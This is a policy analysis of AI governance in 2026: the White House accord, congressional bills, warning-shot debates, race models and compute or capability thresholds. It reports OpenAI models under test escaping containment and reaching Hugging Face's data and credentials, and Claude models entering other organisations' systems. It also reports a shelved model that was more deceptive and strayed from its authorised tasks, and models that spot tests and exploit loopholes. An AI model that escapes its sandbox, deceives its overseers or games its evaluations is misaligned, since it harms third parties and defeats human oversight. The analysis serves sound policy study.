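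The second action was binding and much more abrupt. On 12 June the administration barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company said it would have to switch the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic had still not been told the reason.

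The directive shows that the US government can take a leading AI model off the market almost overnight, without a disaster and without asking Congress. But it was a poor way to govern, because it had no public goal, so nobody outside government could tell whether it had achieved anything by the time it ended.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models reached internal data and credentials, but nobody was hurt.

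Hugging Face announced the attack in mid-July without knowing whose AI was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own and called the incident "unprecedented" (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). It promised better alignment (making models act as their developers intend), stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring. Two days later, the White House was monitoring the matter (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The White House reacted quickly, but its monitoring did not require anyone to act.

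On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account of the breach, calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The term usually means an event that makes a larger danger vivid without being a catastrophe itself. OpenAI's security staff had opened an investigation on 5 July but had not understood how serious the models' behaviour was. In late September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

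People disagreed about what the breach showed. One security specialist whom Muncaster quotes was most worried by how human the models' behaviour had become. Another, Cris Thomas of the software security company Semgrep, said that people, not the AI, had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to keep going. The two readings lead to different remedies. If the main fault was careless management, lawmakers could make companies pay for the damage their tests do. If even careful companies cannot predict their models, somebody may have to limit what they build or test. Birkland found the same kind of contest after oil spills and school shootings, when each side used the event to support its own proposal.

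Meta disclosed another incident in early August, and by late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. The White House announced the accord on 29 September, after ten weeks of disclosures, so it is difficult to attribute the accord to any single one.

### What prompted the accord?

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's now-preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon did not sign.

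*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and use. An internal team, and then an independent auditor, should check that the controls work. A committee of independent board members should oversee this work and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding".

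In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The accord's request that companies ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways supports that reading. Mascellino traces this request to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

But the administration had already settled on voluntary cooperation in June, before anyone knew about the breach. The incidents seem to have changed what the government asked for more than how it asked. The June order was about letting officials see a model shortly before its release. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model, and the breach happened while OpenAI was testing it, so a review just before release could have come too late. The accord also covers training, which would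 be a sensible response to the incident.

The companies were also asking for rules by then, which gave an administration that did not want legislation another reason to offer an alternative. On 15 September, two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Asked about regulation after the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' statement of principles but did not commit to any bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Both views fit the text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

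A voluntary accord may give legislators a text to copy later, or it may ease the pressure on them and delay legislation. It should become clearer which effect is stronger when the first audits are due, or when a company fails to have one.

The four layers closely resemble the checks on American listed companies' accounts, which include internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. Officials therefore had a familiar design to borrow, as Kingdon's theory would suggest for a response that took only weeks. However, they borrowed the easier parts. Financial auditors work to public standards, and under a 2002 law that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord provides neither public standards nor a regulator to inspect auditors, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop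 standards.

### Dates, but no consequences

The accord had no deadlines, but companies and officials agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December |
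| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December |
| Make public its plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December |
| Adopt basic standards of its own for the controls | End of January |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January |

Outsiders should be able to check most of the December promises, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. The January promises are looser. The companies will write the "minimum internal standards" themselves and will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no stated deadline for finishing an audit and no stated criterion for failing one. Defining a pass mark for safety is a harder problem, and it is unclear whether anyone could do it.

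The dates probably still help. Before 3 December a company could keep saying indefinitely that it was working on an audit, and now reporters will know when to ask. But experience with hospital waiting lists suggests that targets work better when missing them has bad consequences. Here the likely consequence is embarrassment, and even that depends on how closely the White House and the press are watching. At the same meeting officials repeated that recent discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat", so the safety audits were no longer the only AI matter on the agenda.

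### Congress, the states and China

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Of the companies, OpenAI most strongly supported talks between the parties in the Senate Commerce Committee, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also found that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

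The most specific proposal reached the Senate floor on the day of the accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting, since unanimous consent fails if even one senator objects.

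Warner's request for unanimous consent was partly a way to put Republicans on record. Senators normally use unanimous consent for measures that nobody opposes, and Warner must have known that Cruz might refuse, so the refusal does not show that one senator defeated a bill the Senate wanted. The debate made clear what the parties disagreed about. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who doubted that Congress needed to move. Cruz shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal answer to the growing patchwork of state laws. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley, another Republican, wanted mandatory testing for national security and planned a bill on companies' liability.

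So by September many senators agreed that there was a problem, and several had drafted or planned remedies, but they had not agreed on one. Congress was in much the same position after the 2008 crisis, when it took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the November election, and otherwise should take up the issue after the election.

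State legislatures had already gone further. California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, a year before the accord, and New York followed in December. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, half the time Warner's bill would allow. No disaster prompted either law. California's governor had vetoed a stricter version in 2024, so legislators already had a proposal and knew his objections.

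Those laws may not last. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan congressional draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Replacing the state rules with weaker federal ones would count as major institutional change, but it would reduce the binding duties on companies. Gokmen and colleagues met the same difficulty when financial crises led governments away from the reforms economists had expected.

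Countries have made less progress with one another. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even though his summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Cruz also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Three years earlier, before any known breach of this kind, both governments had signed the same declaration at Bletchley. The incidents of 2026 therefore did not bring the two governments closer on safety, and the accord covers no Chinese company.

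### What the companies did themselves

Companies can act without a legislature, and two have delayed their own work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

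This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of a safety test. OpenAI did not lose much time, though, because in mid-November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world. The breach may have made the company's managers stricter, but they were also about to raise money. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Schatz had asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for enormous share sales would really regulate themselves. Investors might reward caution if they feared a scandal, or punish it if they feared falling behind.

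Anthropic's stated commitments went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

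Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay was an example of restraint without an acute shock, like the biologists' pause of 1974. But Anthropic had reported its own testing incidents that summer and signed the accord, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have delayed in a quieter year.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and its competitors have not promised to wait.

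The estimate depends on a model of AI research that might be wrong, and it counts only calendar time. Anthropic says it is using the weeks to improve security and alignment, and those improvements could matter more than the two or three days. Still, the estimate suggests that one company's pause gives governments little time to catch up. A government that needed a year to write rules would gain less than 1 per cent of that year.

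The biologists' pause worked differently because almost everyone who could do the experiments joined it. A company that stops alone takes all the losses from stopping, while its rivals gain. In the attrition game, restraint by one company has a large V. An agreement that covered all the leading developers could lower V. The accord's signatories could in principle make one, but so far they have agreed to hire auditors, and none has promised the others to slow down.

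### How fast, and how binding?

Times in the table are counted from ChatGPT's release or, for responses to the Hugging Face breach, from 21 July, when OpenAI said its models were responsible. The time is blank where a response had no single starting event.

| Event | Harm when people responded | Response | Time | Binding on companies? | Dated goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Small data leak | Italy orders a halt | 4 months | Yes | Yes, changes by 30 April 2023 |
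| ChatGPT | None obvious | China's rules take effect | 8½ months | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | None obvious | Biden's executive order | 11 months | Partly | Yes, mainly for agencies |
| ChatGPT | None obvious | Bletchley declaration | 11 months | No | No |
| ChatGPT | None obvious | EU adds model duties to its AI Act | 12 months to the deal, 32 to the duties | Yes | Yes, August 2025 |
| No single event | None obvious | California's frontier law, September 2025 | | Yes | No |
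| Concern about AI cyberattacks | None stated | Trump's order, June 2026 | | No | Yes, framework by 1 August |
| Unexplained security concern | None stated | Export directive on Anthropic, June 2026 | | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Access to internal data | White House monitoring | 2 days | No | No |
| Hugging Face and later incidents | Access to several organisations' systems | White House accord | 10 weeks | No | No |
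| Hugging Face and later incidents | As above | Accord deadlines | 4½ months | No | Yes, December and January |

These responses came within months and did not wait for mass harm, which shows that governments will sometimes act on AI before people die. But the responses to ChatGPT, which had harmed hardly anyone, were stricter than the federal response to a more alarming event, AI models breaking into other organisations' computers. The Biden administration required the largest American developers to report their safety tests, while the Trump administration lets them choose whether to share their models. The change of president is the obvious explanation, but with only two administrations to compare, we cannot tell how either would have reacted to the other's events.

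Binding action came fastest where one body could act under an existing law. The US Commerce Department and regulators in Italy and China needed nobody else's vote. The EU needed many votes but had started work on its law 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The US Congress had neither a ready law nor an agreed bill, and produced no binding rule for frontier models in the ten weeks between OpenAI's admission and the accord. This fits the earlier cases, where institutions moved quickly if they had powers or drafts prepared before the shock.

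The accord is less clearly an example of crisis speed. A president and six rival companies agreed on a text in ten weeks, which is quick, but governments can usually obtain voluntary promises within months, so the accord should be compared with other promises rather than with laws. Seven companies made such promises to Biden's White House in 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, which makes the accord perhaps three times as fast. Delivery has barely begun. When the deadlines were announced, four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, the companies still had until the end of the year to hire their auditors.

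The list also has the same weakness as Collison's list of fast projects, since it starts mainly from events that led to something. The 2023 open letter and the internal warnings at OpenAI led to little or nothing, and there must be many more such cases that nobody has recorded. A fairer test would list AI incidents by severity before looking at what governments did. It would also have to follow each response for several years, because Biden's order would have looked like a success in 2024 but was no longer in force by February 2025.

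## Should anyone count on an AI warning shot?

Many people who expect serious harm from AI hope that a smaller accident will come first and push governments to act. The White House accord is some encouragement to them, because it followed incidents that injured nobody. But it is a voluntary promise to hire auditors, which falls far short of the binding limits most of them want. Relying on a warning shot makes sense only if such events usually lead to useful action soon enough.

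Chatham House makes the most careful case that a crisis could help, though its authors do not wish for one. They argue that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. A severe enough crisis might change both countries' positions. What governments then agreed would depend on the drafts and institutions they had prepared, and unprepared countries would have to follow rules written by others, as many poorer countries did after 2008.

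Chatham House also says the events most likely to lead to lasting rules are easy to explain and hurt all the major powers about equally. They happen in a field where people already trust the experts and governments already have a way to coordinate. An AI failure that froze the world's financial markets would fit this description well. The Hugging Face breach fits it badly, because no international body had responsibility for it and experts disagreed about what it meant. The crisis most likely to produce global rules might therefore produce rules about AI in banking, which is a problem for anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, similarly warns against responding to an emergency with "shallow, local patches".

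### The lesson of gain-of-function research

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to work on the most advanced AI, thinks warning shots would change little. His post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022) compares AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. He argues that governments should find this research easy to stop, because few people profit from it and governments pay for much of it. Yet by October 2022 the world was nowhere near a ban, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people and might have come from a laboratory. Soares considers AI harder to restrain, because companies expect enormous profits from it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that governments that had failed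 to stop gain-of-function research were unlikely to restrain AI.

Replying to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, noted that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and put the remaining hope at perhaps 10 per cent. Other commenters suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning risky laboratory work would be. Kaj Sotala recalled a rule of thumb from the researcher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons were not very useful in modern war and CFCs had substitutes, so V in the attrition game was small. By this rule AI would be hard to ban, because companies and governments want it very much.

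Another reply was that many officials believed the virus had come from animals, so they did not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine preparations, which would help against the next virus whatever its origin. He added that going from a possible laboratory leak to a certain one is a much smaller leap than going from an early AI mishap to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

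Soares's example is a little weaker now, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The response was slow and narrow, since the order came more than five years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency and applies only to US funding.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, thought Soares was focused on the wrong audience. They expected a warning shot to lead AI companies to do more safety work. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model after the Hugging Face breach gives this view some support, though the delay was short.

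### Five steps from accident to action

A warning shot helps only if five things happen. A limited but alarming event has to occur, and influential people have to notice it. They have to attribute it to AI and see it as a sign of worse to come. Then they have to do something useful in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the steps before it have happened. The chance of all five is

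0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make people too pessimistic. The figure for each step must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone who judges the five steps separately, gives each 80 per cent and multiplies gets about 33 per cent. That will often be too low, because one dramatic event might secure all five steps at once, in which case the true chance would be 80 per cent.

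There may also be more than one alarming event. If three are certain to occur, and each has a 41 per cent chance of getting through the other four steps, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79 per cent. This assumes the three outcomes are independent. In practice, the same legislators and public judge them all, and people who see a minor incident every few months may get used to them.

Two of the people who replied to Soares made quick estimates. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 per cent. If one happened, Larsen thought there was an 80 per cent chance that people would respond with more safety work and caution, and a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough, which makes less than 6 per cent overall. Eli Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75 per cent, but gave only a 50 per cent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35 per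 cent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would turn a disastrous future into a good one. Multiplied together, these four figures give about 0.7 per cent.

If a warning shot happens, Larsen's figures imply a 56 per cent chance of success and Lifland's imply 0.9 per cent. The gap exists partly because Lifland counted only futures that would otherwise have ended in disaster. OpenAI called its own breach a warning shot in August 2026, so Larsen's estimate of the chance of a warning shot now looks too low, unless Larsen had something more serious in mind.

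### Noticing, blaming and interpreting

The best evidence on how people respond to an AI incident comes from Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). The firm plays messages to people who turn a dial to show their reactions. Its first round argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of leading AI companies had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face breach came out before the second round, and Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with it in the script. Most participants had not heard of the breach, but the story had a sizeable persuasive effect on them.

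The test measured reactions in the moment, not lasting opinions, and Engagious rewrote its messages between the rounds, so the breach may not fully explain the change in reactions. Still, the result suggests that an event can be persuasive yet go largely unnoticed. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore put most of their effort into persuading people beforehand. They think an accident mainly moves people who already have some idea of what it would mean.

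The public may lose interest before anyone works out the cause. At a Dublin discussion reported in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said it had taken whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to produce enough evidence to act on social media's harm to children. Strait expects harm from chatbots to be even harder to prove because the conversations are private. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University suggested that a failure in automated banking could make people lose trust in banks and governments but not in AI.

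Suppose AI software managing electricity supplies causes blackouts in three regions on the same day. One power company blames the heat, another a faulty update and the third foreign hackers. Engineers take eight months to find that the AI software caused all three, and by then Congress is debating power stations.

Even when the cause of an incident is clear, people can interpret it in a reassuring way. Oliver Habryka, in another reply to Soares, predicted that people would blame a bad chief executive and not AI systems in general. A security specialist similarly blamed the Hugging Face breach on careless management. A near miss is especially easy to dismiss because nothing terrible happened and the company fixed the fault. This makes "warning shot" as hard to pin down as "crisis" was in Rodrik's complaint, because if only events that change minds count as warning shots, then warning shots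 work by definition.

### Would a warning slow down a race?

A government might notice an accident, blame AI for it, fear worse ones and still speed up AI development. Sputnik made the United States build rockets faster, and physicists' warnings about atomic bombs led Western governments to build them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race between AI developers to explain why this could happen again. Here is a simplified version. Two companies are racing, and the first to finish gets W while the other gets nothing. The winner's system has a chance p of causing a disaster, which cancels the prize and costs each company D. On average the winner can expect (1 − p)W − pD and the loser −pD. The advantage of winning is therefore

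(1 − p)W.

The difference between the value of winning and the value of losing does not depend on D. If W is 100 and p is 10 per cent, winning is worth 90 more than losing, whether a disaster would cost each company 200 or 1,000. An accident that persuades both companies that a disaster would be five times as bad therefore gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

A warning shot can even make AI companies hurry. Suppose each company believes its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If winning is worth 100 without a disaster and nothing with one, and a disaster does harm D to each company, the advantage of winning is 90 + 0.1D. If the warning raises the companies' estimate of D from 200 to 1,000, that advantage rises from 110 to 190, because each company also wants to keep the system it considers more dangerous from coming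 first.

One reason for hope is that, in the model, a warning shot can make an agreement to stop worth having, even though without an agreement each company would want to be first as much as before. When D is 200, the winner expects to gain 70. When D is 1,000, even the winner expects to lose 10, so both companies would be better off if neither built the system. The paper similarly concludes that a warning shot would matter only if it were severe enough to make governments change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for the damage they cause. These results depend on the winner taking nearly everything and a disaster hurting both sides equally. A company that expected lawsuits only for its own accidents would have more reason to slow down.

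### How much time would be left?

A response helps only if it takes effect before the harm becomes irreversible. Governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions in five months and the Dodd-Frank Act in 22, but took 41 months to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement.

Suppose that irreversible harm will occur on a fixed date unless governments act, and that a warning shot is equally likely to happen on any day before then. If the harm is three years away, a 22-month response finishes in time only if the warning comes in the first 14 months, which has a 39 per cent chance of happening.

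| Time the response takes | Harm 2 years away | Harm 3 years away | Harm 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 79% | 86% | 92% |
| 22 months | 8% | 39% | 63% |
| 41 months | 0% | 0% | 32% |

These figures are probably too generous. An AI system has to be fairly capable before it can cause an accident that frightens legislators, so a convincing warning is more likely to come late than early. Rules meant to prevent accidents have also usually taken longer than the five months it took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions.

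Nobody knows how far away the harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts produced after the Bletchley summit, records that some of them think the gravest risks are decades away, while others expect society-wide harm within a few years. If the danger is decades away, even the slowest response in the table would come in time. People who accept the same evidence about how governments respond may therefore disagree about warning shots only because they disagree about how soon AI will cause harm.

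AI will also change while governments respond. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis described it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release about a dozen models during five months of government negotiations, and more than 50 in 22 months. These counts exaggerate progress, because developers often release cheaper or smaller versions of the same model.

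The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a better guide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length triples every year, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in five months, 7.5 in 22 months and more than 40 in 41 months. Recent progress has been faster. The report used evidence from before December 2025, and a year later the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If legislators design rules around the model that caused an accident, companies might be selling much more capable models by the time the rules take effect.

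Governments may also lose the power to act long before any catastrophe. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), this could happen if the chips needed for advanced AI spread too widely for anyone to control, if better methods reduce the number of chips needed, or if a company publishes a dangerous model for download, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when governments have passed the point of no return, and therefore recommends inexpensive steps now that would keep a later halt possible. If Barnett is right, a government could respond quickly to a warning shot without knowing that it was already too late.

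### Acting before the evidence arrives

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and it may be impossible to limit the harm if AI's abilities leap suddenly. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

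AI's abilities can change within months, while researchers need time to collect evidence of the effects on society. There is now strong evidence about AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but for the dangers of future systems, researchers depend on models, laboratory studies and theory. People like the idea of a warning shot partly because it would supply the missing evidence, but a government that does nothing until one happens is still making a choice.

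A rough calculation shows what that choice depends on. Suppose that a rule costs C, has a chance w of preventing a harm of size L, and that there is a chance q that the harm will become unavoidable before strong evidence appears. Acting early is worth its cost if

C < w × q × L.

If C is 10, L is 1,000 and w is 20 per cent, early action is worthwhile when q is above 5 per cent. If the rule has only a 2 per cent chance of working, q would have to be above 50 per cent. Someone who takes the danger very seriously can therefore still oppose a badly designed rule. C can include injuries as well as money, as it did in the swine flu programme of 1976. The calculation leaves out what governments learn by waiting, which favours delay, and the evidence an early rule might produce, which favours acting.

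The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that early warning systems could ease the dilemma. Some developers test their models for dangerous abilities and have promised safeguards if they find them, so they could act on test results without waiting for an accident. But the 2026 edition says that models more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

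### Concern without a catastrophe

Other advocates think governments don't need a disaster to act, because public concern is already growing. American polls from before the Hugging Face breach support this. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people were using AI more but liking it less, and that most worried it would cut jobs. In May, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) described a growing backlash, mostly over jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and cited a Gallup survey in which only 18 per cent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI.

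Public support for rules also came before the breach. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a larger survey, conducted between 5 July and 1 August, in which 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

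Half the voters in a September survey said AI was moving too fast, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. In October, 64 per cent of adults said so in an AP-NORC poll reported by Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Opinion may have hardened after the breach, but the difference could also come from the wording or the samples, since the first poll questioned only voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

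Some who expect action without a catastrophe also argue that past disasters are a poor guide. Politicians could wait for the next oil spill without risking their own lives, but an uncontrolled AI could kill them too, so they should treat it more like a threat of war. Like any forecast in the attrition game, this argument works only on politicians who believe it. Personal danger does not guarantee cooperation either. COVID-19 put Britain's prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, but governments still took five years to adopt a pandemic treaty.

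A lack of public support did not hold up American AI rules in 2026. Engagious found that participants backed six AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A frightening accident could still make voters care more about AI than about other issues, and legislators might then find it harder to go home without passing a law. But the accident would not settle Warner and Cruz's disagreement about how much power a regulator should have.

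## Is there a measurable goal for AI safety?

A regulator with the powers Warner wanted would still need a clear goal. Operation Warp Speed could measure progress by counting vaccine doses, and the Y2K council by counting repaired systems. AI safety has no obvious equivalent, partly because safety means that something does not happen.

A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a rare danger. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 99 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little help in telling the two risks apart, although one is ten times the other. It would take about 300 such years to rule out a 1 per cent annual risk with 95 per cent confidence. Airlines, by contrast, can measure their safety because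 they make tens of millions of flights a year, most of them much like earlier flights.

AI systems also keep changing, so a safe year with one generation of models is only partial evidence about the next. The smallpox virus was much the same in 1977 as in 1967, so teams could tell whether they were making progress.

People also disagree about which harm matters most. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) covers four classes of severe threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Reducing one threat can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted organisations would make them harder for terrorists to get, but it would also give those organisations more power. Many voters care more about jobs and electricity bills than about any of the four, and Cruz sees falling behind China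 as a danger in itself.

Governments and companies therefore need a measurable proxy for safety. For the proxy to work well, the main parties must accept it, outsiders must be able to check it, and companies must find it hard to satisfy without becoming safer. The last condition matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people make it a target.

### Computing power

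Lawmakers have most often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, pose serious risks. Compute is fairly easy to check because large clusters of chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity. A company also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can get early warning.

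In December Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on the 10²⁶ line. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computing power. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, wrote that the total included later stages of training, and thought the disclosure was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. The line may therefore still catch the very strongest models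 while missing others that are not far behind.

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Suppose that each year researchers need only a third as much compute as the year before to produce the same abilities. Abilities that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Lawmakers could cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, but it would then cover more and more small companies.

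That prospect has already reduced support for the measure. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft safety bill in Congress that set the threshold at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's objection that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But a threshold high enough to avoid most opposition will miss capable models.

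### Dangerous abilities

Companies' own safety frameworks use a more direct measure, what a model can do. A developer sets a threshold by naming in advance an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the scales that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each built on such thresholds.

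The results are much harder to interpret than a count of operations. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 14 of 40 succeed with it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +34. If the company's threshold were 10 points, the company could truthfully say it did not know whether the model had crossed it.

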